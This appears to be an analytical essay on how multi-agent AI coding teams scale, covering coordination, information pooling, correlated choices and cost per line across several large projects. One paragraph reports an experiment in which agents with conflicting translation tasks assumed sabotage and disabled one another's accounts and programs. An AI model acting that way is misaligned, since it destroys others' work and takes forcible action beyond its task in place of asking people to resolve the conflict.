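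Newer models merged most of their work even in large teams. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the agents rarely worked together, and each kept almost entirely to its own files. This approach resembles Parnas's advice to programmers and prevents conflicts, but it works only if the pieces fit together. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes and also often edited files that other agents had written.

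Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. This is surprising because other accounts describe hierarchy as essential. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a second-hand summary of work on very large agent teams, reports that 20 agents without a hierarchy slowed until they produced only as much as two or three. They waited for one another to release locked files and avoided difficult tasks. If that is right, output per agent was roughly proportional to team size to the power −0.7, compared with −0.12 to −0.34 in the studies of human teams. This figure deserves little weight without the original measurements, and Carlini's 16 agents had no hierarchy either.

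Merged pull requests aren't necessarily useful, so the game experiment doesn't measure how much a team's real output falls as the team grows. An experiment on group decisions comes closer to measuring what is lost when each agent has only part of the information. Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they had in common favoured the wrong choice, and the right one became clear only if they pooled the rest. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups using the best model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17–36%.

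Anthropic designed this test to be difficult, so typical losses should be smaller. Still, similar situations occur in large software projects. For example, one agent might know that a customer's old files use an unusual date format, while everyone else agrees on a design that can't read them.

Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a team to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. Ten copies of a model therefore don't provide ten independent opinions, even when they are used as reviewers.

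### How cost grows

Adding agents mainly saves calendar time. If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, 16 agents can finish it at most 6.4 times faster than one agent, and 1,000 agents at most 9.9 times faster. The 1,000-agent Fermat run used perhaps twenty times as many agents as the original and was about nine times faster.

The larger team also used only a third as many output tokens, so its size didn't make costs rise sharply. A better model and the results carried over from the original run probably explain the saving. Agent teams also have an advantage over human teams here, because an agent uses almost no tokens while waiting for work, whereas a waiting employee still gets paid.

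The three software projects cost similar amounts per line of finished code: about $0.20 for the compiler, $0.21 for Bun and $0.15 for the GitHub runtime. Cost rose roughly in proportion to size over an eightfold range, but this doesn't rule out a diseconomy of scale. The compiler was the smallest of the three and the only one that wasn't a translation. If translating is easier per line than writing new code, the two larger projects should have been cheaper per line, and a diseconomy could have offset that saving. Three projects with different models and goals aren't enough to separate these effects.

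Jørgensen and Kitchenham suggested a kind of controlled experiment that agents have made affordable. For less than the Bun port cost, a researcher could have the same model build a dozen programs of different sizes from equally detailed specifications, then compare the cost per function point.

### Projects with no program to copy

An OpenAI product is the main example of agents building something large that didn't already exist. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's account, a team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, it had a working product with about a million lines of code, none typed by a person. The team estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

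People were much more involved than in the other projects. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven, who therefore put in between 15 and 35 person-months. They decided what the product should do, described it to the agents and built the tools that let agents check their own work. By the team's estimate, writing the code by hand would have taken 150 to 350 person-months. COCOMO II gives about 5,900 for a million lines, which suggests that the line count greatly overstates the size of the product. (It includes documentation and infrastructure, and agents tend to write verbose code.)

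Anthropic's fantasy games are the opposite case, with a vague goal and no human direction. All of them were bad. They ran too fast for human players and had incomprehensible interfaces. Even the well-coordinated teams, which merged nearly all their work, produced poor games. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of direction from people. The agents had only twelve hours, which is a short time to make a game, but they apparently weren't heading towards a good one.

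Conflicting instructions can also make agents work against each other. Anthropic instructed three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that someone was sabotaging them and began to disable one another's accounts and programs. Agents running Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with the two oldest models, the conflict either ended by force or was not resolved. Departments in large organisations often want incompatible things, so agents working for them would have to notice such conflicts and ask someone to resolve them.

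The compiler designer Chris Lattner reviewed the C compiler's code and was generally impressed. In Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner argues that AI is automating the implementation of software, which makes the design and long-term care of a program more important. The other projects fit that description. Agents can now do several person-years of work by dividing it up, provided that a computer can check the pieces and the whole. For products that people have yet to define, the evidence supports only the more limited claim that agents can do most of the building while engineers keep deciding what to build. OpenAI's team more than doubled in five months, so the agents hadn't removed the need for those engineers.
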